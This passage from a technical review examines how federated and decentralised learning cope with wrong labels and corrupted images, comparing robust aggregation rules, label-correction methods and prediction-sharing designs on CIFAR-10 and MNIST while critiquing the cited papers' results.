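None of these runs includes a clean-only baseline. When each client holds a single digit, the mislabelled client has all the examples of its digit, so excluding that client would still leave the model unable to learn the digit. Even a perfect rule therefore could not restore the original accuracy.

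### The same pattern with human errors

The results of Jiang and colleagues on CIFAR-10-N, whose labels contain human errors, support the argument in a larger federation of 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The figures are average precision.

| Spread of classes | FedAvg | Coordinate-wise median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 87.42% | 86.10% | 86.02% | 74.58% |
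| Uneven | 83.85% | 83.03% | 81.05% | 68.61% |
| More uneven | 81.37% | 78.47% | 75.75% | 44.16% |

FedAvg's lead over the trimmed mean grew from 1.4 to 5.6 points as the clients' data became more varied from one client to another. Krum did worst because it keeps only one client's update per round, and with uneven data no single client has enough examples of every class.

With heavier noise, the median overtook FedAvg, reaching 52.35% against 49.44% when the share of random wrong labels rose from 0% at the first client to 80% at the last. Neither result is good, so most recent work tries to find and correct the wrong labels instead of changing how the server combines updates.

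### Finding and correcting wrong labels

Many methods start by using the loss to find wrong labels, because examples with wrong labels have a high loss until the network memorises them. In Jiang and colleagues' MaskedOptim method, the clients first train normally for 30 rounds. Each client then calculates the global model's average loss on each class of its own data and sends these averages to the server, which uses them to sort the clients into a cleaner and a noisier group.

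The cleaner clients continue as before. At the noisier ones, each image's label becomes a list of class probabilities that starts at the original label. Training adjusts this list along with the network, and an extra loss term keeps it from moving too far from the original. The server combines the models with a geometric median, though plain averaging gave nearly the same accuracy (71.74% against 72.41%).

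With random label errors at rates from 0% to 80%, MaskedOptim raised precision to 64.80%, from 49.44% with FedAvg. With rates up to 40%, precision rose by only 1.3 points, although the model found a larger share of each class's images. On a collection of news articles, FedAvg did slightly better than MaskedOptim at both noise levels.

The loss is also an unreliable way to find wrong labels when clients have uneven data, as *FedRG* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose a client has 500 pictures of dogs and 5 of foxes. Its model learns dogs well and foxes badly, so the foxes have a high loss even if their labels are correct. A method that removes high-loss examples would remove the foxes, much as a trimmed mean removes the sevens.

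In FedRG, the clients first train a network without labels, teaching it to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. They then group the features into clusters and work out which clusters each label usually falls in. FedRG flags an image as suspect if its label is unusual for its cluster. Five correctly labelled fox images can pass this test if the network places them near other foxes, however high their loss is.

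Some federations contain both honest mistakes and attacks. In *Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils*, Augello, De Paola and Lo Re consider Android users who label apps as safe or harmful. Some users make mistakes, and an attacker with many false identities reverses every label. When Augello and colleagues measured the distances between the clients' updates, clean and malicious clients formed separate groups, and clients with honest mistakes lay between them. Their system trains a model with the most reliable clients, and the others use it to correct their labels. The paper reports high accuracy with up to 80% of the training data corrupt.

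### Keeping similar images together

Methods of this kind need some reasonably clean clients to provide a trustworthy model. Amgain and colleagues designed their method for federations that have none. It relies on a second network already trained on other images without labels. Each client keeps a copy of this network and never changes it, so the copy cannot learn the client's wrong labels.

Local training works as follows:

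1. The client takes a batch of 50 images and passes them through both the fixed network and the model it is training.
2. For each image, it finds the four most similar images in the batch according to the fixed network.
3. It adds a term to the loss that is small when the model's own features for the image are close to those of its four neighbours and far from those of the rest.

For image $j$, with features $z_j$ in the model and a set of neighbours $N_j$, the added term is

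$$-\log\frac{\sum_{k\in N_j}\exp(z_j\cdot z_k/T)}{\sum_{l}\exp(z_j\cdot z_l/T)}$$

where the lower sum runs over the whole batch. The product $z_j\cdot z_k$ is large when two images have similar features, and the constant $T$, set to 0.3, controls how strongly the term reacts to differences. The client multiplies the term by 3 and adds it to the ordinary loss.

Suppose a picture of a cat has the label "truck". The ordinary loss pushes its features towards those of trucks. The added term pulls them towards its four neighbours, which are probably cats too and mostly have labels other than "truck". To memorise "truck" for this one picture, the model would have to separate it from pictures that look like it, which the added term penalises. In the test where 70% of clients were noisy and each noisy client had at least half of its labels replaced, the loss on wrong labels did not fall sharply the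 way it had under FedAvg.

The next table compares the method with two others on CIFAR-10. FedCorr first looks for clean clients and uses their model to correct the labels of the rest. FedLN-AKD also uses a fixed network, but trains each client's model to copy that network's features directly.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 70% of clients noisy, 20–100% of labels replaced | All clients noisy, 50–100% replaced |
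|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.21% | 41.87% |
| FedCorr | 80.43% | 47.64% |
| FedLN-AKD | 81.18% | 50.58% |
| Amgain and colleagues | 80.96% | 64.91% |

When 30% of the clients were clean, the three methods were about equally good. When no clients were clean, FedCorr's lead over FedAvg fell from 10 points to 6 and FedLN-AKD's from 11 to 9, while the new method's rose from 11 to 23. On bone X-rays with the same heavy noise, the new method raised the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of each class that the model finds, from 46.99 to 71.91.

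Part of this gain comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that the fixed network had learned from and FedAvg did not use. In another test, Amgain and colleagues gave both methods a larger model and let FedAvg start from the fixed network's parameters. FedAvg then reached 75.35% on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.83% for the new method from a random start. Using both together gave 77.70%. Starting from the fixed network requires every client to train and send a model of the same design, which may be too large for a phone, whereas the new method works with a smaller model.

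The quality of the fixed network also matters. When 70% of clients had at least half of their labels replaced, accuracy was 79.31% with the usual fixed network and 86.34% with a newer one. An untrained network with random parameters still reached 71.67%, compared with 64.14% for FedAvg, perhaps because pictures with similar colours and layouts get similar features in any network. On images of stained tissue, the untrained network gave no improvement.

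When human annotators had made the labeling errors, the method barely outperformed a simpler one. On CIFAR-10-N, it reached 74.48% accuracy, compared with 74.20% for symmetric cross-entropy, a modified loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels and needs no second network. FedAvg reached 64.37%.

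## Bad data in a network without a server

Decentralised federated learning works without a central server. Each client is a node in a network and exchanges models only with its neighbours, the nodes it is directly linked to. Each node keeps its own model, so there is no single global model. Sakarvadia, Hudson and colleagues (2025), in *Topology-Aware Knowledge Propagation in Decentralized Learning*, give two reasons for this design: a server is a single point of failure, and many real networks do not connect every device to one centre.

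In each round, a node trains on its own data, sends its parameters to its neighbours, and then averages their parameters with its own. If it weights them by dataset size, as FedAvg does, node $i$ ends the round with

$$w_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in N(i)}n_j\,\tilde w_j}{\sum_{j\in N(i)}n_j}$$

where $N(i)$ is the node itself and its neighbours, $n_j$ is the number of examples on node $j$, and $\tilde w_j$ is node $j$'s model after local training. If every node had a link to every other, this would be the same average that a server computes.

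### How a fault reaches a node three links away

Suppose four nodes with equal datasets form a chain, A–B–C–D. Faulty data shifts one of A's parameters by 1, and the nodes then stop training and only average their parameters.

| Rounds of averaging | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
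| 10 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Many | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The shift reaches D in the third round. The amount that arrives is the product of the averaging weights along the path. B gives A a weight of 1/3, C gives B 1/3, and D gives C 1/2, so the product is 1/18, or about 0.06. *DICE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a general formula of this kind that also includes the effect of local training at the nodes in between, and concludes that influence decays exponentially with the number of links.

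That decay applies to a single path. In later rounds, more of the shift reaches D by slower routes, for example after staying at B for a round, and D's share more than triples. With a server, each of the four nodes would have a shift of 0.25 after one round.

A ends up with a weight of 0.20 instead of 0.25 because it has only one neighbour. B and C have two each, and a shift starting at either would settle at 0.30. Under this averaging rule, a node's long-run weight is proportional to

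$$n_i\sum_{j\in N(i)}n_j$$

which is the size of its own dataset times the total amount of data in its neighbourhood. In real training, A would add a new shift every round and the other nodes' training would push back, so the models would settle at a balance, as in the greenhouse example.

The shape of the network determines how long corruption takes to spread. *Population Scaling or Data Dilution?* (2026) compares networks of 10 to 200 nodes and shows that the rate at which a ring evens out differences between models falls with the square of the number of nodes, so a ring with twice as many nodes takes about four times as long. Models in random networks stayed close to agreement.

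### Fours and nines on fifty nodes

Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data*, tested what bad data does in such a network. They divided the handwritten digits of MNIST among 50 nodes and altered some of the nines to look like fours. An image generator turned a nine and a four into lists of numbers, mixed the lists, and decoded the mixture into a new picture. At a strength of 0.95, the picture looks almost exactly like a four but still has the label "9", so this fault is close to a wrong label. (The printed formula gives the 0.95 to the nine, which is the opposite of what the text describes. The formula for the share of altered images is reversed in the same way. Both are probably slips of notation.)

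The network grew one node at a time. Each new node linked to one existing node and was more likely to choose one that already had many links. This produces a few highly connected hubs, while most nodes have a single link. Nodes trained for up to five passes over their data in each of up to 1,000 rounds. For comparison, Sabella and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network with a server and on pooled data.

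In the most severe runs, Sabella and colleagues altered 90% of all nines. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so this is about 5,400 images. They placed the altered images in two ways, which they call balanced and unbalanced.

| | Spread out | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes with altered nines | The 45 most central | The main hub |
| Altered nines at each of these nodes | 120 | 5,400 |
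| Genuine fours at each of these nodes | 120 | 120 |
| Corruption rate at these nodes | 10% | 83% |
| Genuine nines at each other node | 120 | 12 |

The next table gives F1 scores for the two digits in the best round. Each pair shows the score without corruption, then with it. The test images were all genuine.

| | Fours | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.991 → 0.837 | 0.980 → 0.831 |
| Server, spread out | 0.992 → 0.666 | 0.985 → 0.790 |
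| Server, concentrated | 0.986 → 0.952 | 0.976 → 0.929 |
| No server, spread out | 0.989 → 0.640 | 0.982 → 0.758 |
| No server, concentrated | 0.986 → 0.927 | 0.976 → 0.886 |

The same number of bad images did far more harm when many nodes held them than when one did. Overall accuracy fell by at most 10 points, but this figure understates the problem because eight of the ten digits were not involved.

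### Why the fours suffer more than the nines

When the altered images were spread out, scores with a server fell by about 33 points for fours and about 20 for nines, even though the fours had not been altered. The models had learned from the training data that something shaped like a four is often a "9", so they mistook more of the genuine fours in the test for nines. They still recognized most genuine nines, which don't look like fours.

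The F1 scores measured with a server, 0.666 for fours and 0.790 for nines, are close to those of a model that calls half of the fours "9" and makes no other mistakes. On a test with 1,000 of each digit, such a model would find 50% of the fours with perfect precision, which gives an F1 score of 0.667. It would find all the nines, but only 1,000 of its 1,500 "9" answers would be right, which gives 0.80. A model that cannot tell altered nines from genuine fours would also be expected to get half of the fours wrong, since each affected node had equal numbers of the two.

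The untouched class was clearly damaged more only when the bad images were spread out, although Sabella and colleagues present its greater damage as a general finding. On pooled data the two digits lost about the same. In the concentrated layout the nines lost more than the other digit (9 points against 6 without a server), probably because 49 of the nodes had only a dozen genuine nines each.

### Why one bad node did less harm than forty-five

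With a server, each node's averaging weight is its share of the images. In the spread layout every node has 1,200 images, so the 45 affected nodes have 90% of the weight. In the concentrated layout the hub has all 5,400 altered nines and 1,080 other images. That is 6,480 of the 60,000 images, so the hub has only about 11% of the weight.

These weights matter only because the nodes train for many steps between averages. If the nodes took a single full step per round, as in the greenhouse example, both layouts would give the same result as pooled training. With longer local training, however many bad images the hub has, it can move only as far as its own best model, and the server then gives that model a weight of 11%.

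This also explains how the concentrated layout could beat pooled training, with 0.952 against 0.837 for fours. In the pooled data, 5,400 altered nines conflict directly with 6,000 genuine fours. In the concentrated layout, that conflict occurs at one node, and the other 49 have only genuine fours. In the spread layout, it occurs at 45 nodes, each with too few images to learn the faint traces that might distinguish a generated four from a real one, which may be why spreading the data out was worse than pooling it.

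If this account is right, the network's tolerance of a hub with bad data depends on long local training, and a network whose nodes averaged their models after every step would lose most of that tolerance. Sabella and colleagues did not vary the amount of local training.

### Is the robustness built in?

Sabella and colleagues attribute the small losses in the concentrated layout to averaging, which they say prevents any single node from having a disproportionate influence, "however central" it is. That description fits the hub's 11% influence with a server, but their averaging rule gives the hub much more influence when there is no server.

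A node whose only neighbour is the hub has 1,092 images and the hub has 6,480, so the hub's model makes up about 86% of that node's average in every round. If the hub has 12 links, the formula for long-run weight gives it about 35% of the weight in the whole network, three times its weight under a server. This agrees with the direction of the results, since the concentrated fault did more harm without a server than with one.

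The loss for fours was still only 6 points, perhaps partly because a classifier changes its answer only when the score for the wrong digit overtakes the score for the right one. A bad model with a third of the weight can narrow the gap between those scores in the other models without changing their answers. The hub's neighbours also correct their models through local training in each round before passing them on. The figure of 0.927 is an average over 50 nodes, so it could hide worse results at the hub and its neighbours.

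A different set of weights would have limited the hub more reliably. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses weights that give every node the same long-run influence. Two neighbours give each other's models equal weight, which is smaller the more links either of them has, and each node gives the remaining weight to its own model. The hub would then have had 2% of the long-run influence. Peng and colleagues prove that, with these weights, the error caused by wrong labels is of the same order as with a server, whatever the shape of the network.

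To test the claim about centrality, Sabella and colleagues would also have needed to put the same concentrated data on a node at the edge of the network, but they always put it on the most central node.

The study's evidence comes from one easy dataset, one pair of similar digits, one type of network and a fault close to a label flip. At a strength of 0.5, where the altered pictures are halfway between a nine and a four, the fault had much less effect, and the results with and without a server were similar. Blurred or noisy photographs could have different effects. The study also has no baseline trained only on the clean data, so part of the loss may come from having only 600 genuine nines left.

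### A clean neighbour

In the spread layout, the five nodes with genuine nines were the least central. Sabella and colleagues mapped the scores for one such network and found that nodes linked to at least one of these five did better on fours than the network as a whole.

The averaging weights may explain this. A node with two neighbours, one of them clean, gives the clean model a third of the weight. With a server, clean models would have only a tenth. The benefit shrinks at well-connected nodes. A hub with 12 neighbours, one of them clean, gives the clean model 1/13 of the weight, or 8%.

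Sabella and colleagues infer that denser networks may resist bad data better, because clean nodes would have more neighbours. *DART* (2024) supports this with experiments on deliberate attacks. It reports that random networks with more links per node were more robust, and that a fully connected network behaved much like one with a server.

But more links also dilute each clean neighbour, and Sabella and colleagues' results show that the gain from adding links is limited. Their network had the fewest links that can connect 50 nodes, and their runs with a server are equivalent to a network with every possible link. Going from the fewest links to every possible link raised the score for fours only from 0.640 to 0.666 in the spread layout, which is within the margin of error. When 90% of the weight is on corrupted nodes, mixing the models more thoroughly cannot do much. The gain was similar in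 the concentrated layout, from 0.927 to 0.952, but there it was well outside the margin of error.

### Does it matter where the bad node is?

Sakarvadia and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence on centrality. To measure how well unusual knowledge spreads, they added a red square to the corner of 10% of one node's images and relabeled them all as a single class. They tested how often each node's model assigned that class to new images with the square. The experiments used four image datasets and one dataset of number sequences, on 36 networks with 8 to 64 nodes.

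Sakarvadia and colleagues compared only the four best-connected nodes in each network as starting points for the altered data. Even among these, the data reached fewer nodes when it started at one with fewer links. It also spread poorly between tightly knit groups with few links between them. In the networks with hubs, adding links helped it spread.

These results probably overstate how easily an ordinary fault would spread. No other node has images with a red square, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the false rule, whereas the altered nines conflict with genuine fours at every node. Still, a faulty node's position can clearly matter, and the other nodes may have little clean data to counteract a fault that affects only rare inputs.

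Sakarvadia and colleagues also tried giving well-connected neighbours more weight. This raised accuracy on the altered images by an average of 123% compared with ordinary weights. It would be useful for rare but correct data, though they warn that it spreads unwanted data just as well.

### Rejecting a bad node can cut the network

A robust rule such as a trimmed mean has fewer models to compare in a network without a server, because each node uses only its neighbours' models. How well the rule works then depends on the share of bad models in each neighbourhood, which can be much higher than in the whole network.

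Peng and colleagues tested this with ten nodes, one of which had reversed labels, as in their experiments with a server. In one network, the nine clean nodes formed a line, and the bad node was linked to all of them. A clean node at the end of the line averaged three models: its own, its one clean neighbour's and the bad node's. A third of the models it averaged were therefore bad, compared with 10% across the whole network. In another network, the bad node sat in the middle of a line, so the clean nodes on either side could exchange knowledge only through it. A rule that rejects the bad node's model also stops the two sides from learning from each other.

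When each node held different classes, plain weighted averaging was the most accurate method on both networks, for both MNIST and CIFAR-100, while the trimmed mean and several other robust rules lost a lot of accuracy. When the classes were spread evenly, the robust rules matched averaging on the line, and some were more accurate than averaging when the bad node was linked to everyone. This matches the earlier results with a server, but the network's shape is an added risk for the robust rules. In the network of Sabella and colleagues, rejecting the hub would split the other 49 nodes into as many separate groups as the hub has links.

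An alternative is to let a bad node pass on other nodes' models while limiting what it adds from its own data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization*, do this in two stages. The nodes first train together as usual to get a rough shared model. Each node $m$ then measures its gradient $g_m$ on that model, which should be small if its data agree with the model, and multiplies its learning rate by

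$$\gamma_m=e^{-\lambda\lVert g_m\rVert}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strict the method is. With $\lambda=2$, a node with a gradient of size 0.1 keeps 82% of its learning rate and one with a gradient of size 2 keeps 2%. The second node still averages its neighbours' models and sends the result on, but hardly trains.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 50 nodes, each holding data from five classes. On the bad nodes, every label was moved up by one. Ordinary averaging and the robust rules did worse as the share of bad nodes rose and as the number of neighbours fell. The new method came close to the clean-only baseline in almost all cases.

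Unlike a server using secure aggregation, each node receives its neighbours' models separately, so it can also check them directly. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, each node had five neighbours, one of which had random labels or noisy inputs. The node estimated whether each neighbour's latest training step would raise or lower the node's own loss on a test example, and these estimates distinguished most of the faulty neighbours from the others.

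Both checks need a reliable reference, either a roughly correct shared model or good test examples. Wu and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the nodes are bad and that the rest have the same best parameters. If 45 of 50 nodes had altered nines, the rough shared model would mostly reflect the bad data. The five clean nodes might then have the largest gradients, in which case the method would reduce their learning rates instead of the bad nodes'.

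## Clients with different models that learn from each other's predictions

FedAvg and the robust rules combine parameters, so every client needs the same network design. But a large hospital may run a network with 11 million parameters and a rural clinic one with fewer than a million, and a server cannot average parameter lists of different lengths. In prediction sharing, or federated distillation, the clients instead run their models on the same pictures and exchange their predictions, so only the list of classes has to match.

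Clients also send less data when they share predictions instead of parameters. Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Who to Trust?* that each client sent about 2 MB of predictions while training a text classifier, compared with 172 MB for a method that shares parameters.

Corrupted data can spread this way too, because a client that has learned from distorted photographs passes on its mistaken answers.

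### One round of prediction sharing

Designs differ in detail, but a typical round has four steps:

1. Each client trains its own model on its own labelled data.
2. It runs the model on a set of unlabelled public images and records the probability that the model gives to each class.
3. The clients exchange these probabilities through a server, which in some designs averages them first.
4. Each client trains on the public images, adjusting its model so that its probabilities move closer to those of the others.

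In step 4, a client that copies is called a student, and a client it copies from is called a teacher. Every client can be both at once.

Suitable public images can be hard to find, especially in medicine. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2026) reviews 51 studies, 77% of which used generated, synthetic or hybrid data for this purpose.

### How a confident teacher misleads a correct student

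The usual measure of the gap between two sets of predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a teacher with probabilities $q_i$ and a student with probabilities $p_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

It is zero when the teacher and student give every class the same probability, and it becomes large when the teacher gives a high probability to a class to which the student gives a low probability.

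Suppose the public picture shows a cat and there are three classes. The student predicts "cat" but isn't certain, while the teacher is nearly certain of a wrong class.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Confident wrong teacher | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Student after one step towards it | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Unsure wrong teacher | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
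| Student after one step towards it | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The KL divergence is 0.83 for the confident teacher and 0.24 for the unsure one. A network gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to each score is $p_i-q_i$. With the confident teacher, a gradient step of size 1 lowers the student's score for "cat" by 0.55 and raises its score for "dog" by 0.60, which is enough to change its answer from "cat" to "dog". The unsure teacher also prefers "dog", but after a step of the same size the student still answers "cat".

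With several teachers, the student adds up the divergences, and the gradients cancel when its probabilities equal the average of the teachers' probabilities. If two teachers correctly favor "cat" with the same probabilities the student started with (0.60, 0.30 and 0.10) and the third is the confident wrong one, the average is 0.42 for "cat" and 0.50 for "dog", so the one confident mistake outweighs the two less confident correct answers.

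This influence is limited because no client can give a class a probability above 1. Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024) use this limit to bound the harm in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*. Two sets of probabilities are never more than $\sqrt2$ apart, so if a share $\alpha$ of the clients is bad, the average moves by at most $\sqrt2\,\alpha$. One bad client in 20 can therefore move it by at most about 0.07. In their experiment, FedAvg collapsed when 10% of clients sent random noise as parameters, while prediction sharing lost little accuracy even when 45% sent random labels. The gap between the two methods would probably be smaller for accidental faults, which rarely produce such extreme parameters.

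### Four architectures and fifteen kinds of damage

*Robust Asymmetric Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Corrupted Clients* (Fang, Ye and Du, 2025) tested prediction sharing on distorted photographs. It extends *Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning under Data Corruption* (Fang, Ye and Yang, 2023).

Fang and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 types of corruption at five severities. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather such as fog, and digital faults such as JPEG compression. Researchers often use CIFAR-10-C to test finished models, as *DART* does, but Fang and colleagues also trained on such images. They picked the type and severity at random for each image, so JPEG compression affected only about one corrupted image in 15, and its effect cannot be separated from that of the other types. Some corrupted images are probably almost as good as the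 originals, since *DART* notes that brightness changes distort a picture very little.

Each of four clients had 10,000 images and a different network: ResNet10, ResNet12, ShuffleNet or MobileNetv2. The public data were 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, whose classes differ from those of the clients' images. An apple, for example, has no correct label among classes such as "cat" and "truck", so the clients could only compare their models' responses to the public images. Each client first trained alone for 40 passes over its own data, and then the clients exchanged predictions for 40 rounds.

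In each run, all four clients had the same corruption rate (0, 0.5 or 1), so no run mixed clean clients with corrupted ones. The clients differed in the quality of their networks.

### The strong clients lose and a weak one gains

In symmetric exchange, every client learns from all the others. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Client | Clean data, alone | Clean data, exchange | Half corrupted, alone | Half corrupted, exchange |
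|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet10 | 82.63% | 81.18% | 68.75% | 61.37% |
| ResNet12 | 82.57% | 81.29% | 68.46% | 63.71% |
| ShuffleNet | 68.58% | 71.46% | 57.14% | 56.08% |
| MobileNetv2 | 78.14% | 80.50% | 57.41% | 59.34% |
| Average | 77.98% | 78.61% | 62.94% | 60.13% |

Compared with training alone, exchanging predictions raised average accuracy by 0.6 points when the data was clean but lowered it by 2.8 points when half of the images were corrupted. The two ResNets lost 7.4 and 4.8 points, and only MobileNetv2 gained.

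Even with clean data, the ResNets lost over a point each, while the two weaker networks gained over 2 points. This is to be expected when teachers are averaged, because a strong student's teachers are mostly worse than it is. Corruption seems to have made this trade-off worse, perhaps because the models made more mistakes for one another to copy. Fang and colleagues similarly attribute the harm to clients repeatedly exchanging wrong knowledge.

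However, the harm did not keep growing with the corruption rate. When every image was corrupted, exchanging predictions lowered the average by only 0.8 points, from 61.43% to 60.65%, and both weaker clients gained. The results have no error margins, so the small gain with clean data and the small loss at a rate of 1 could both be due to chance. The 2.8-point loss at a rate of 0.5 is the main evidence that corruption can turn collaboration from helpful to harmful.

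Exchanging predictions can raise accuracy by far more than 0.6 points when clients have little data. Kovalchuk and colleagues gave 20 clients 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images each, evenly spread over the classes, and used public images from the same ten classes. Accuracy was 42.40% for clients training alone and 58.04% after a single exchange. Fang and colleagues' clients had ten times as many images, so they had less to gain from one another. Similarly, in the greenhouse example, joining helped only the clients with few records.

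### Why two methods beat training alone

Fang and colleagues also compared six published methods with the local-only baseline. The first column shows results from the setting above, with half of each client's images corrupted. The second shows results at the same corruption rate when the mix of classes differed between clients. All figures are average accuracy on clean test images.

| Method | What the clients share | Even data | Uneven data |
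|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only | Nothing | 62.94% | 65.32% |
| FedMD | Average class scores on public images | 61.03% | 69.53% |
| FedDF | Combined predictions on unlabelled images | 60.10% | 68.19% |
| FCCL | Outputs on public images, aligned through their correlations | 61.15% | 69.57% |
| RHFL | Predictions on public images, weighted by confidence | 55.93% | 67.68% |
| KT-pFL | Predictions, with learned weights for who learns from whom | 70.49% | 69.70% |
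| FedProto | Average features of each class | 71.18% | 69.84% |

With even data, the first four methods did worse than training alone, while KT-pFL and FedProto beat it by about 8 points.

The way these two methods share knowledge may explain part of this. In FedProto, each client shares the average of its network's features over all its images of a class, for example about 1,000 cats. The labels are correct, so a blurred cat may slightly shift the average for cats, but the client doesn't pass it on as a dog. KT-pFL still uses predictions, but its weights let each client learn more from some teachers than from others.

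RHFL also gives clients different weights, yet it came last. Fang and Ye (2022), in *Robust Federated Learning With Noisy and Heterogeneous Clients*, designed it for wrong labels, so distorted images with correct labels are an unfair test. *Federated Learning and Class Imbalances* (2026) avoided the opposite mismatch by leaving the 2023 method of Fang and colleagues, designed for distorted images, out of a comparison on wrong labels. RHFL's figures for clean and corrupted test images may also have been swapped, because at this corruption rate all four of its clients did better on the corrupted images, which happened with no other method. If they were swapped, RHFL's accuracy on clean images was 60.62%, still below the baseline.

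A difference in local training could also explain why only two methods beat the baseline. The rows for FedMD, FedDF, FCCL and RHFL are identical in the 2023 and 2025 papers, while KT-pFL and FedProto appear only in the later one. The 2023 formula set the number of local passes per round to the size of the public dataset divided by the size of a client's dataset, which is 5,000/10,000, or half a pass. If the program rounded this down, the clients did no training on their own data between exchanges. The 2025 formula guarantees at least one pass, so KT-pFL and FedProto may have done better partly because their clients trained more.

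The uneven-data runs support this suspicion. They appear only in the 2025 paper, so all the methods were probably trained the same way. In these runs, every method beat training alone, and the gap between the two groups shrank from about 10 points to 2 or less in most comparisons. Uneven data could explain why exchanging predictions helped, since clients can learn about their rare classes from others, but it does not easily explain why FedMD nearly matched KT-pFL.

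The loss from symmetric exchange at a rate of 0.5 has the same weakness, because that result also comes from the 2023 paper. The loss may come from clients with half-corrupted data copying one another and training too little on their own labels, rather than from corruption in general.

### Learning only from better clients

The 2025 paper's remedy is to make the exchange one-way. Before each round, all clients take the same test, and each then learns only from clients that score at least as well as it does. If there are no ties, the best of the four clients learns from none of the others, the second-best from one, the third from two and the last from all three.

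| Half of each client's images corrupted | Alone | Symmetric exchange | One-way learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet10 | 68.75% | 61.37% | 80.19% |
| ResNet12 | 68.46% | 63.71% | 82.58% |
| ShuffleNet | 57.14% | 56.08% | 74.09% |
| MobileNetv2 | 57.41% | 59.34% | 79.67% |
| Average | 62.94% | 60.13% | 79.13% |

This is 16 points higher than training alone and only 2 points below the 81.23% that one-way learning reached with clean data. Every client improved, including the two ResNets.

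An earlier attempt to favour reliable clients had achieved much less. In the 2023 version, each client distorted the public images in two random ways, and clients whose predictions changed little received more weight. At a rate of 0.5, this raised the average from 60.13% to 60.47%, and at a rate of 1 it lowered the average from 60.65% to 59.99%. The reason may be that the printed formula multiplies a client's own learning step by that client's reliability, so a reliable client learns more from everyone, and unreliable clients keep their influence over others. Even the extra learning may have been small, because the optimiser, Adam, divides its steps by the usual size of the gradient, which largely cancels a constant weight.

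### Where the 16 points come from

One-way learning should protect strong clients from weak teachers, but that alone cannot explain why the strong clients improved so much, because a client without a teacher trains alone. ResNet12 finished at 82.58%, although no model was better than about 69% when the exchange began.

One-way learning kept about 90% of its gain when Fang and colleagues updated the ranking every five rounds instead of every round. With every image corrupted, training alone gave 61.43%, while one-way learning reached 77.65% with updates every round and 76.02% with updates every five rounds. This suggests that most of the gain did not come from the two ResNets taking turns as teacher. They started almost level, so one could learn from the other, overtake it and teach it in the next round. But the less frequent updates left the leading client without a teacher for five rounds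 at a time, which should have reduced the gain sharply if most of it came from these turns.

Extra local training is a simpler explanation. Under the 2025 formula, 40 rounds of exchange add at least 40 passes over each client's own data to the initial 40. Fang and colleagues describe the local-only baseline as training without federated learning, so it is unclear whether those clients received the extra passes. The symmetric results are from 2023, when the clients may have had half a pass per round or none.

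Other figures also suggest that the baseline models had not finished learning. The local-only clients lost 15 points when half of their data was corrupted, and only 1.5 more when all of it was. Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite with their 15 distorted clients, where corrupting half of the images had little effect and corrupting the last fifth caused most of the loss. With clean data, where 40 passes may have been enough, one-way learning improved the two ResNets by only about 1 point each.

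Another problem is that the ranking uses part of the test set. This probably did not inflate the results much, because four clients require only six comparisons per round, or 240 over the whole run, and each shows only which of two models is better. A bigger problem is that a real federation would need a trustworthy set of labelled images for the ranking, and many have none.

A test with 20 clients, five for each architecture, gives better evidence that choosing teachers helps. One-way learning had higher average accuracy than symmetric exchange in almost every round. This comparison was new in 2025, so both methods probably had the same amount of local training. Measuring how much of the 16-point gain comes from the choice of teachers would require two more runs of the four-client experiment with the same number of local passes, one with symmetric exchange and one with no exchange.

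An experiment on the ranking also needs clients with different corruption rates. In the existing runs, the ranking mainly separates strong architectures from weak ones. These runs don't show whether it would protect a clean client with a small network from a corrupted client with a large one, since the large network might still score higher on the test and become the teacher.

### Training each model to withstand distortion

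Choosing better teachers does not repair a client's own data, so Fang and colleagues also changed the local training in two ways.

The first is augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. The program applies random sequences of operations such as rotation and shearing, blends the results, and mixes them with the original. It uses none of the 15 corruption types, so the model cannot simply learn the faults it will meet in the test. An extra loss term keeps the model's predictions similar for the original and two altered copies.

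The second is contrastive training, which pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes different classes apart. This worked badly at first with heavily altered images, probably because the changes hid the object. Fang and colleagues therefore used lightly altered images for the main comparison. Each heavily altered image only had to be as similar to the other images in the batch as its lightly altered version was.

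| Average accuracy | Clean training data, corrupted test | Half corrupted, clean test | Half corrupted, corrupted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way learning | 65.93% | 79.13% | 74.44% |
| With augmentation | 75.84% | 80.14% | 76.57% |
| With contrastive training too | 77.43% | 81.08% | 77.84% |

Augmentation helped most when the models had trained only on clean images and were then given corrupted ones. Models already trained on corrupted images gained much less.

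### Judging teachers without a clean test set

Recent work tries to detect bad teachers without a shared labelled test set. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* still lists the lack of a well-trained teacher as an open challenge.

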